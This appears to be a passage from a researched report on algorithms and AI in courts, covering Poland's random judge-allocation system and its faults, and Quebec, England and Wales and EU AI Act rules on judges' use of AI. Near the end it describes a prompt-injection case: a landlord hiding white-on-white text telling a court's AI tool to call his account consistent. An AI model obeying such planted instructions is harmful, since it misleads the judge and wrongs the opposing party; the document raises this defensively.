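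Relying on the parties to challenge errors works well when the errors are visible. For example, an opposing lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. Stephen Gageler, Australia's chief justice, has warned that judges are becoming "human filters" for competing AI-generated arguments, which he considers unsustainable. This method also requires a capable opponent, and many litigants have no lawyer.

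Individual litigants are poorly placed to notice errors that are visible only across many cases. If software sends too many tenants' claims to a procedure without a hearing, each tenant sees only one claim and has nothing to compare it with. A central authority with records of every case could find the pattern quickly. But its officials will look for what they care about, and if they mainly want uniformity, they may never check whether the standard result is unfair to tenants.

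The contrast is less sharp in practice. Chinese judges still have to apply the law to the facts of each case, and in 2025 a Beijing court criticised litigants for fake cases. Common-law courts have often accepted secret software. Lim and Akdemir note that American courts admit DNA evidence produced by an algorithm if it is accurate overall, even when its source code is secret, and Loomis never saw the weights behind his COMPAS score. But Loomis at least knew about the score and could challenge it on appeal, whereas a Chinese litigant whose award shrank after a warning has no way to find out about the warning.

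### How Poland draws a judge

Poland's System of Random Allocation of Cases, known by its Polish initials SLPS, has assigned judges in the ordinary courts since January 2018. The Ministry of Justice runs it. It learns nothing from past cases and follows fixed steps, which *Algorytm losowania utworzony na podstawie dokumentacji analitycznej v111* (2021) sets out for an earlier version:

1. The system loads the list of active judges in the relevant division who hear that type of case.
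2. It calculates an assignment cost for each judge, a figure it uses to even out workloads.
3. The judges with the lowest costs form a pool of a set size.
4. A hardware random number generator picks one of them as the reporting judge, who leads the case.
5. The system adds the cost of the new case to that judge's workload and adjusts the figures for the next draw.

The judges therefore do not all have an equal chance of being drawn. Suppose six judges, A to F, have costs of 10, 11, 12, 15, 18 and 20, and the pool takes the three with the lowest costs. A, B and C each have a one in three chance, and the others have none. If a clerk enters the wrong number of days of absence for B and the system raises B's cost from 11 to 16, D replaces B in the pool. Testing the random number generator would not reveal the mistake.

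People supply such inputs. IRCAI's *Random Allocation of Judges System*, which draws on CEPEJ's public list, describes the system as ruling out any human interference. But Dariusz Mazur, a deputy justice minister, told parliament in a November 2025 letter that full automation isn't possible and that court staff will still have to set some of the parameters. The ministry is linking the system to the courts' case registers so that staff have less to enter by hand (Mazur, 2025).

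### The fight over the algorithm

Soon after the system started, news media reported that it had assigned several politically sensitive cases about the same person to one judge. This looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence of manipulation because it can also happen by chance. If each case is equally likely to go to any of ten judges, three cases about one person will all go to the same judge 1% of the time. Among 1,000 people with three cases each, this would happen to about ten. It is impossible to tell whether the assignments were random without the records of the draws.

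The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, fought the ministry for four years over access to the algorithm. It won in April 2021, when Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of how the system chooses a judge is public information. The foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) quotes the court's reasoning that the algorithm isn't only technical information, because it is closely tied to the situation of the citizens whose cases the courts hear. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams. *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, from the University of Warsaw's DELab, notes that the ruling left the limits of this right of access uncertain.

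Jan Żankowski, an engineer whom the foundation asked to read the material, found that it explained the procedure well enough for someone to write similar software. But he argued that publishing the source code wouldn't be enough to earn public trust. The ministry could run a slightly different program from the one it published, or someone could repeat a draw until they got the judge they wanted. Even with a fair random number generator, up to five secret draws from a pool of three would produce that judge 87% of the time. He also worried about a switch labelled "Exclude from the draw", because the document didn't make clear who controlled it.

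### Unpredictable before the draw, checkable after it

Defendants should be able to calculate their risk scores in advance, but being able to predict the judge would defeat the purpose of a random draw. A lawyer who knew that a strict judge was next could wait a day before filing. People need a way to confirm afterwards that the draw followed the rules.

Żankowski suggested using a public source of chance, such as lottery results or share prices. For example, a court could publish a numbered list of the judges in the pool, with A as 0, B as 1 and C as 2, and commit to using that evening's lottery numbers. If the numbers add up to 157, dividing by three leaves a remainder of 1, so B gets the case. No one can predict the result before the draw, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. The court must publish the list before the draw so that no one can reorder the judges after seeing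 the numbers.

Poland uses a hardware random number generator instead, so outsiders can't repeat the draw, but they can read a report on it. In a March 2025 letter to parliament, Mazur (2025) said that anyone can find the report for a case by entering its number on the ministry's website, and that the ministry has published reports in bulk since October 2024. The reports record the date of the draw and the random order in which the system processed the cases, according to the government website gov.pl.

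Such a report proved useful in February 2025, when a claim spread that only one judge had taken part in the draw for a case about the government's Justice Fund. Three days after the draw, the Warsaw court published the report on the professional judges and explained that the draw had covered all its first-instance judges except those who were exempt. Mazur thinks the rumour arose because people misread the system's second report, which covered the draw for lay judges.

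Bulk reports also allow statistical checks. In 3,000 fair draws from pools of three, the judge with the lowest cost should win about 1,000 times, and in 19 out of 20 sets of draws the count will be within about 50 of that. A count of 1,100 would justify an investigation. But this test would miss a single rigged case, and a politically motivated manipulator might need only one. Catching that requires a log of every attempted draw and every change to the inputs, kept by someone who can't edit it.

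### Faults that the ministry found

Mazur's November letter describes the errors in the system's first year as serious, with a significant effect on allocation. It also lists nine faults found since December 2023, none of which the ministry considers critical. One update left absent judges out when the system shared one judge's existing cases among colleagues, contrary to the courts' rules. The ministry noticed within three days and sent every court instructions for working around the fault. (The letter dates the repair to July 2025, but this is probably a slip for 2024, since it also states that the repair took a month, and gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025) has the next version in use by June 2025.)

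Two other faults could have put the wrong people on a case. One let staff reduce a three-judge panel to a single judge through a particular sequence of steps, and the other let them replace a panel judge with a court official who isn't a judge. The contractor found the first in testing, and a ministry team found the second. The ministry knows of no case in which staff reduced a panel this way.

The list is the ministry's account of its own system. An audit of the source code, configuration and resistance to attack was due to finish on January 10, 2026, but the ministry does not appear to have published the results. Even if the audit showed that outsiders can't break in, court staff could still have entered the wrong absences.

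In a video quoted in 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister, made the much more serious allegation that one person in the ministry could determine which judge got which case. He attributed the claim to IT specialists. He also used judges' nickname for the system, "ziobrolotek", which combines the names of a Polish lottery and Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it. Żurek gave no evidence in the video and was criticising a political opponent's project, so the claim needs confirmation from the logs or an independent audit.

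He also complained that drawing all three members of a panel put judges on so many panels that they had to run between hearings, which slowed cases. Under his change, the system draws only the reporting judge. The head of the division selects the other two under a procedure that the court's president sets after consulting a body of judges. This may well shorten delays, but a person now chooses two of the three judges, and those choices need a public record at least as much as the draw does.

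### Who can contest an allocation

To find out how the system had picked his judge, a former defendant in a criminal appeal asked the regional court in Zamość for the pool, the judge's position in it, the workload before the draw, the figures for absences and case cost, and the identity of the staff who had entered the data. The provincial administrative court in Lublin dismissed his complaint in *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026). It accepted that such data are public information in principle, but held that he couldn't use freedom of information law for his own case and should have consulted the case file or asked for the judge's removal.

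The result is odd because a journalist with no stake in the case might have obtained the data, while the person with the strongest reason to check them could not. The court's answer is reasonable only if the file contains the pool and the figures behind it. Asking for a judge's removal is also an awkward way to correct a wrong absence entry, because the error has nothing to do with whether the judge is biased.

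The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem on October 15, 2026. A Warsaw judge had been released from her cases, and the system had drawn a replacement. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* (2025) records the Warsaw court's concern that a judge has no effective remedy against a decision on allocation. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the Court of Justice held that the new court still counted as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, but that the system should operate under transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people. Those rules matter more if nobody can challenge an allocation directly, because published rules and records are then the main protection left.

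### Errors too small for any judge to notice

Suppose 50 judges each handle 200 small claims a year, and sorting software wrongly sends 3% of the claims, or 300, to a procedure without a hearing. If tenants lose 60% of those cases without a hearing but would have lost 45% with one, the error makes 45 tenants lose who would have won after a hearing. That averages fewer than one per judge, so every judge could review every file carefully and still not notice the error.

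A court could find the fault by having people sort a random sample of claims without seeing the software's choice. In a sample of 400, they would find about 12 on the wrong track. They could then use the log to check whether the mistakes had something in common, such as handwritten attachments, and to find the other claims affected. The log would need to record the software version, the input, the result and any change a person made.

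China's courts already keep logs of this kind, mainly to monitor judges, but the logs could also be used to test the software. If a supervisor or appeal court regularly agrees with judges who ignored a certain warning, the warning is probably wrong. If the rate of agreement were published, judges could see when they can safely depart from the usual range. Someone other than the system's owner should do the checking. According to a work plan from the Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, the ministry monitors how Polish courts apply the allocation rules. It also runs SLPS, so its own mistakes may get less attention than the courts'.

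A tenant needs notice of the track, the judge and the expected date while the court can still change them, and a person to whom she can object. An audit that finds the pattern a year later doesn't help her if she has already lost. She can't see the other 9,999 claims, so she shouldn't have to prove that the software made a mistake. It should be enough to explain that she has an envelope to show the judge and needs a hearing.

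## Rules on what judges may leave to AI in Quebec, England and the European Union

Courts could choose to adopt most of the safeguards described so far. Quebec, England and Wales, and the European Union now have written rules, which differ on where assistance ends and deciding begins. Quebec's courts set limits by task and advise judges not to use AI for anything close to a decision. In England and Wales, the judiciary approves certain tools and holds judges responsible for any output they use. The EU regulates the tool as a product, and its AI Act will let software draft a judgment if the software's maker and the court meet a list of duties.

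### Quebec's list of tasks

The chief judges of Quebec's courts signed common guidelines on generative AI on August 31, 2026, five months after the press reported a ruling in the province that appeared to cite invented cases. Under Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide who wins, or write any part of the analysis. They should also not use it to find outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to respond to that information.

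A judge may use AI to correct or translate her own writing, build a chronology from facts she has already identified, summarise testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms, or find information in a document she supplies. She has to check every result against the source.

These permissions are narrower than they look. "Her own writing" doesn't include draft judgments, and she shouldn't give a tool any confidential or identifying data, or her notes on a pending case. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. Before asking AI to summarize a tenant's testimony, she would have to remove everything that identifies the tenant, the landlord and the flat, which could take longer than writing the summary herself. Oddly, the rules allow AI to supply the basis for a purely descriptive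 passage in a judgment but not to proofread the judgment.

The chief judges object on principle that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, even in part (Cour supérieure du Québec (2026)). The Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also mentions the practical reason that the courts have no secure, authorised tool of their own. Such a tool would solve most of the confidentiality problem, so the courts could change the rule on proofreading and keep the rule on reasoning. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* reports that the Superior Court has already let about 20 judges use AI in a closed environment for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding cases (Millán (2025)).

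The guidelines are recommendations, but one passage states that AI "must not" determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. It is therefore unclear how much freedom a judge has to disagree.

### Approved tools in England and Wales

The English judiciary's position statement dates from October 9, 2026, and complements its guidance for individual judges. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026) reports that under the statement, AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the main safeguard, which is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

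Pilots have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, accessible language and administrative tasks. They also examined how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, offer business-grade data protection and have no web access. These requirements protect case papers, but the tools can't look up precedents online, so judges still need a legal database to check citations.

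A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses any new product or use for legal, ethical, operational and security issues before it goes ahead. The group also gives people a way to raise concerns. The Judicial College trains judges, and the judiciary will revise its approach as pilots and everyday use reveal new risks.

Judges already use AI routinely for some tasks. In New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, explains that a judge writes a judgment in the normal way, then AI suggests how to anonymise it, and the judge can accept or ignore each suggestion.

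Legal research is less settled. The judiciary's guidance warns against using AI for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary*, but Scottish Legal News reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that do legal research and analyse case material. A tool connected to a reliable database could justify an exception, but until the judiciary makes one, the government's trial conflicts with the guidance.

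### When a court tool counts as high-risk in the EU

Under the AI Act, a court tool can be high-risk if its provider (the company or body that develops it) intends it to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. One of these purposes is enough, according to the European Commission's published examples. High-risk tools are legal but subject to extra duties.

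Some tools with such a purpose are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. To qualify under Article 6(3), which *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* reproduces, a tool must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result
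- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk category. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside that category altogether under *Recital 61*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble. The recital also states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

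Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before they market the tool, they must document their reasons and register the tool in an EU database, but authorities see the reasons only if they ask. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reduced the information providers have to register.

The Commission's examples come from draft guidelines of May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list as not exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026). If the draft stands, the three sets of rules treat common tasks like this:

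| Task | Quebec | England and Wales | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymise an unreleased judgment | No, if it is still a draft | Already in use | Not high-risk |
| Transcribe a hearing | Not until a court has assessed a tool | Covered by pilots | Not high-risk |
| Build a chronology | Yes, from facts the judge has identified | Covered by pilots | Not high-risk |
| Summarise evidence | Yes, if purely descriptive | Covered by pilots | May be high-risk if it selects key arguments |
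| Find precedents that fit the facts | Not among the permitted uses | Guidance warns against it | High-risk |
| Write the reasons | No | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | High-risk |

The EU column shows only whether the AI Act imposes extra duties. The Act does not prohibit judges from having AI write their reasons, whereas Quebec's guidelines advise judges against using it even to correct punctuation in theirs.

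The draft also classes software that assigns cases by workload or specialisation as administrative, but this classification could change if the software also assesses whether a case needs a public hearing. The sorting tool that wrongly sends tenants' claims to a procedure without a hearing might therefore be high-risk, even though it doesn't predict who should win.

### What providers and courts have to do

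The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, test accuracy and robustness, build in automatic logging, and give the court usable instructions. The July amendment's preamble lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks these requirements address.

A court that uses the system is a "deployer" under the Act. Articles 26 and 27 require it to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out, and keep the logs for at least six months. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. If the system helps decide something about individuals, the court must tell them. The guidance for England and Wales imposes no such general duty.

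Public chatbots fit these rules badly because their providers don't market them for judging. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a judge who pastes one case file into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose. No judge could realistically test the chatbot's training data.

### Human oversight under Article 14

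The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 mostly concerns what the overseer is able to do, so a judge could still sign a draft unread even if the tool had every one of these features. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person to check an AI draft, even if the draft says a witness lied.

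*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and so failing to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a court, the context includes the judge's caseload, and a provider's warning about over-reliance doesn't give the judge more time to read the file. It is also hard to prove or disprove afterwards that a judge was aware of the bias, and the bail trials give little reason to assume that a judge's power to override leads to better decisions.

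### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a tenant who loses her case to ask the court for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right if the court based its decision on the output of a high-risk system and she believes the decision harmed her fundamental rights.

That could help her a great deal if the court told her which findings came from the model. But the court might argue that it complied by writing that a language model summarised the evidence and the judge decided. The article also doesn't expressly require a faithful account of what made the model favour the landlord.

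National or EU law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to mean that the right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law comes first. That law's provisions on explanations mainly concern fully automated decisions, so Article 86 could matter more for a draft that a judge has edited.

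### December 2027, or August 2030

The duties for high-risk AI systems used in courts were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act will not apply to systems already in service on that date unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities, a drafting tool that a court installs in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without the required logs or oversight features. The provider could also supply the same model of the tool to other courts after the deadline for new systems, under the same exemption.

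Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model inside a tool should count as one, because a new model can reverse results, as in the experiment on the car accident. This should apply even if the supplier leaves the screens and buttons alone, in which case the design may look the same to the judge.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A tenant who asked for an explanation today might first have to argue about whether the right applies before then.

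Until then, the right to a fair trial, data protection law and each country's own rules still bind European courts. A few parts of the AI Act also apply. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Courts that use AI must also help their staff learn about it. This duty used to require a sufficient level of knowledge, but since the July amendment, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI, everyone must have effective access to a human judge, and AI output never binds the court.

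### One draft under three sets of rules

Suppose the two sides in the deposit dispute file 300 pages of evidence. A language model summarises the evidence and proposes findings that the landlord posted the list of damage on day 28 and that the tenant's account is not credible. The judge reads the draft, rewrites some sentences and signs.

In Quebec, the judge could use a summary that only reports what each side said, once she had removed the identifying details and checked it against the file. She should not have asked the AI for findings, even if she rewrote them, because the guidelines advise against having AI assess credibility at all. The guidelines leave unclear how much a summary may omit before it stops being descriptive.

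In England and Wales, the judge would need to use an approved tool and verify the whole draft. The summary resembles the piloted uses. It is harder to say whether the findings would be allowed, because AI must not "displace" the assessment of evidence. If she copied the findings without thinking, AI clearly displaced her assessment. If she read all 300 pages and agreed with the draft, she could say she had assessed the evidence herself, but no one, including her, could be sure she would have reached the same view without it.

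The EU's rules would allow the whole exercise, but the tool would be high-risk because it interprets facts and proposes conclusions. Her editing wouldn't exempt it, because the exemption for improving completed work applies only when a person does the work first. Under the Commission's draft, a similar tool that recommends whether a case is admissible isn't exempt, even if court staff review the recommendation. From December 2027, the court would have to tell the tenant and landlord about a newly installed tool of this kind. It is less clear whether a tool that only wrote the summary would be high-risk, because the draft says only that the answer "could be different" if software summarises or selects key arguments.

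### Whether summarising can be separated from judging

Quebec's guidelines define most carefully what judges may leave to AI. They allow AI to help only with descriptive selection, which reproduces what someone said, and in what order, in a way that a judge can verify. This excludes normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible.

The distinction works well for a full index of who said what and on which page. It fails when the summary has to be short. If the landlord testified, "I posted it on the Tuesday, or it might have been the week after," a summary that reads "The landlord testified that he posted the list on the Tuesday" can be traced to the source but omits the most important words. A one-page summary of 40 pages of testimony has to leave out nearly everything, and someone has to choose what matters.

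A judge can keep that choice by setting the criterion herself. Instead of asking the tool for the key evidence, she could ask for every passage that mentions when the landlord posted the list, with page numbers. Under Quebec's rule on chronologies, the judge likewise identifies the facts before the tool arranges them. The Commission's draft is looser. It treats a tool's own reconstruction of the timeline from the evidence as mere organisation, even though leaving out a postmark can decide a case about a deadline.

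Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* says that summarising long transcripts saves time without fundamentally changing the judge's role. That is plausible if the judge was at the hearing and remembers details such as a witness's hesitation, but less plausible if the summary is of written evidence she has never read.

Even transcription can affect what a judge believes. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports concerns that social workers' use of AI transcription is damaging the integrity of written documents in family cases. Rules about judges' use of AI don't cover errors in a social worker's notes. The Commission accepts in its draft that inaccurate court transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but it doesn't treat transcription as high-risk because it classifies tools by their purpose rather than the harm they could do.

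### How anyone would find a breach

A judge in Quebec who had AI write her findings would probably go undetected unless the AI invented something. The guidelines don't require her to tell the parties or keep the prompts, and they name no body to check compliance. The optional checklist includes a question about whether her use of AI could withstand hypothetical disclosure to the public, but only she answers it. A party could complain to a disciplinary body, which would have to decide whether ignoring a recommendation is misconduct.

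The guidelines also address judges but not their staff, even though an intern and a clerk caused the errors in the two American cases. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts reported having rules for law clerks.

In England and Wales, the steering group can withdraw a bad tool, and approved tools make central records possible. But the group can't tell from a finished judgment whether the judge verified each output, and it wouldn't see a judge's use of a private chatbot. Parties may soon face stricter rules than judges. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use” to court* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council wants AI use in witness statements and expert reports declared to the court. Under that proposal, the landlord would have to disclose that AI helped write his statement,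 but a judge who had AI summarise it generally wouldn't have to disclose that.

The EU will have the strongest checks on the tools themselves, since authorities can demand documents from providers and logs will record what a system produced. But logs kept for six months may be gone if an appeal court hears the case a year later. Article 74 also bars authorities from interfering with courts' judicial work, so an inspector could confirm that the override button works but could not ask a judge why she didn't press it. The tenant would have to raise that question on appeal, and would need to know enough to do so.

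### What a strict rule saves and what it costs

The best argument for Quebec's approach is that it doesn't depend on judges catching errors in text they have already read. The guidelines warn of anchoring, where the first answer a person sees pulls later judgments towards it. They also warn that documents from the parties can contain hidden instructions. For example, a landlord could put white text on a white page telling the tool to describe his account as consistent, and the judge would see only an ordinary letter and a favourable summary.

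The guidelines also point out that AI may save less time than it appears to. Suppose a judge works 1,000 hours a year on cases that take five hours each, so she decides 200. A tool saves her an hour of reading per case, but checking its summary properly takes 40 minutes. She can then decide about 214 cases a year. Without the checks she could decide 250, so a court that expects 250 leaves her no time to check.

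Strict rules have drawbacks for the parties too. Deciding fourteen more cases a year would still shorten the queue, which matters to a tenant who may need her deposit to pay for her next home. New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm’s edge* (2026) mentions proposals to use AI-assisted decisions for low-value claims, where a slow judgment can cost more than the dispute is worth. A ban without an approved alternative may also lead judges to hide their use of AI, since several Quebec judges were already using AI tools on their own by 2024.

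Quebec's guideline that draft judgments should stay out of AI tools can also reduce accuracy. The Commission gives the example of a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual points the draft doesn't address. It could flag the envelope postmarked on day 40 before the judge signs. The Commission's draft guidelines exempt this tool from the high-risk duties as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve the point, but a Quebec judge who used it would be going against Quebec's guidelines. The tool carries less risk of anchoring than a proposed finding does, since the judge has already made up her mind when she consults it.

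Quebec's ban on AI-written findings is therefore easier to defend than its ban on using AI to check a finished draft. The ban on checks should end once the courts have a secure tool. Whether the judge formulates her own analysis before consulting AI matters more than how the task is labelled. The optional checklist already covers this step and keeping a record of the analysis, and the courts could make both compulsory.
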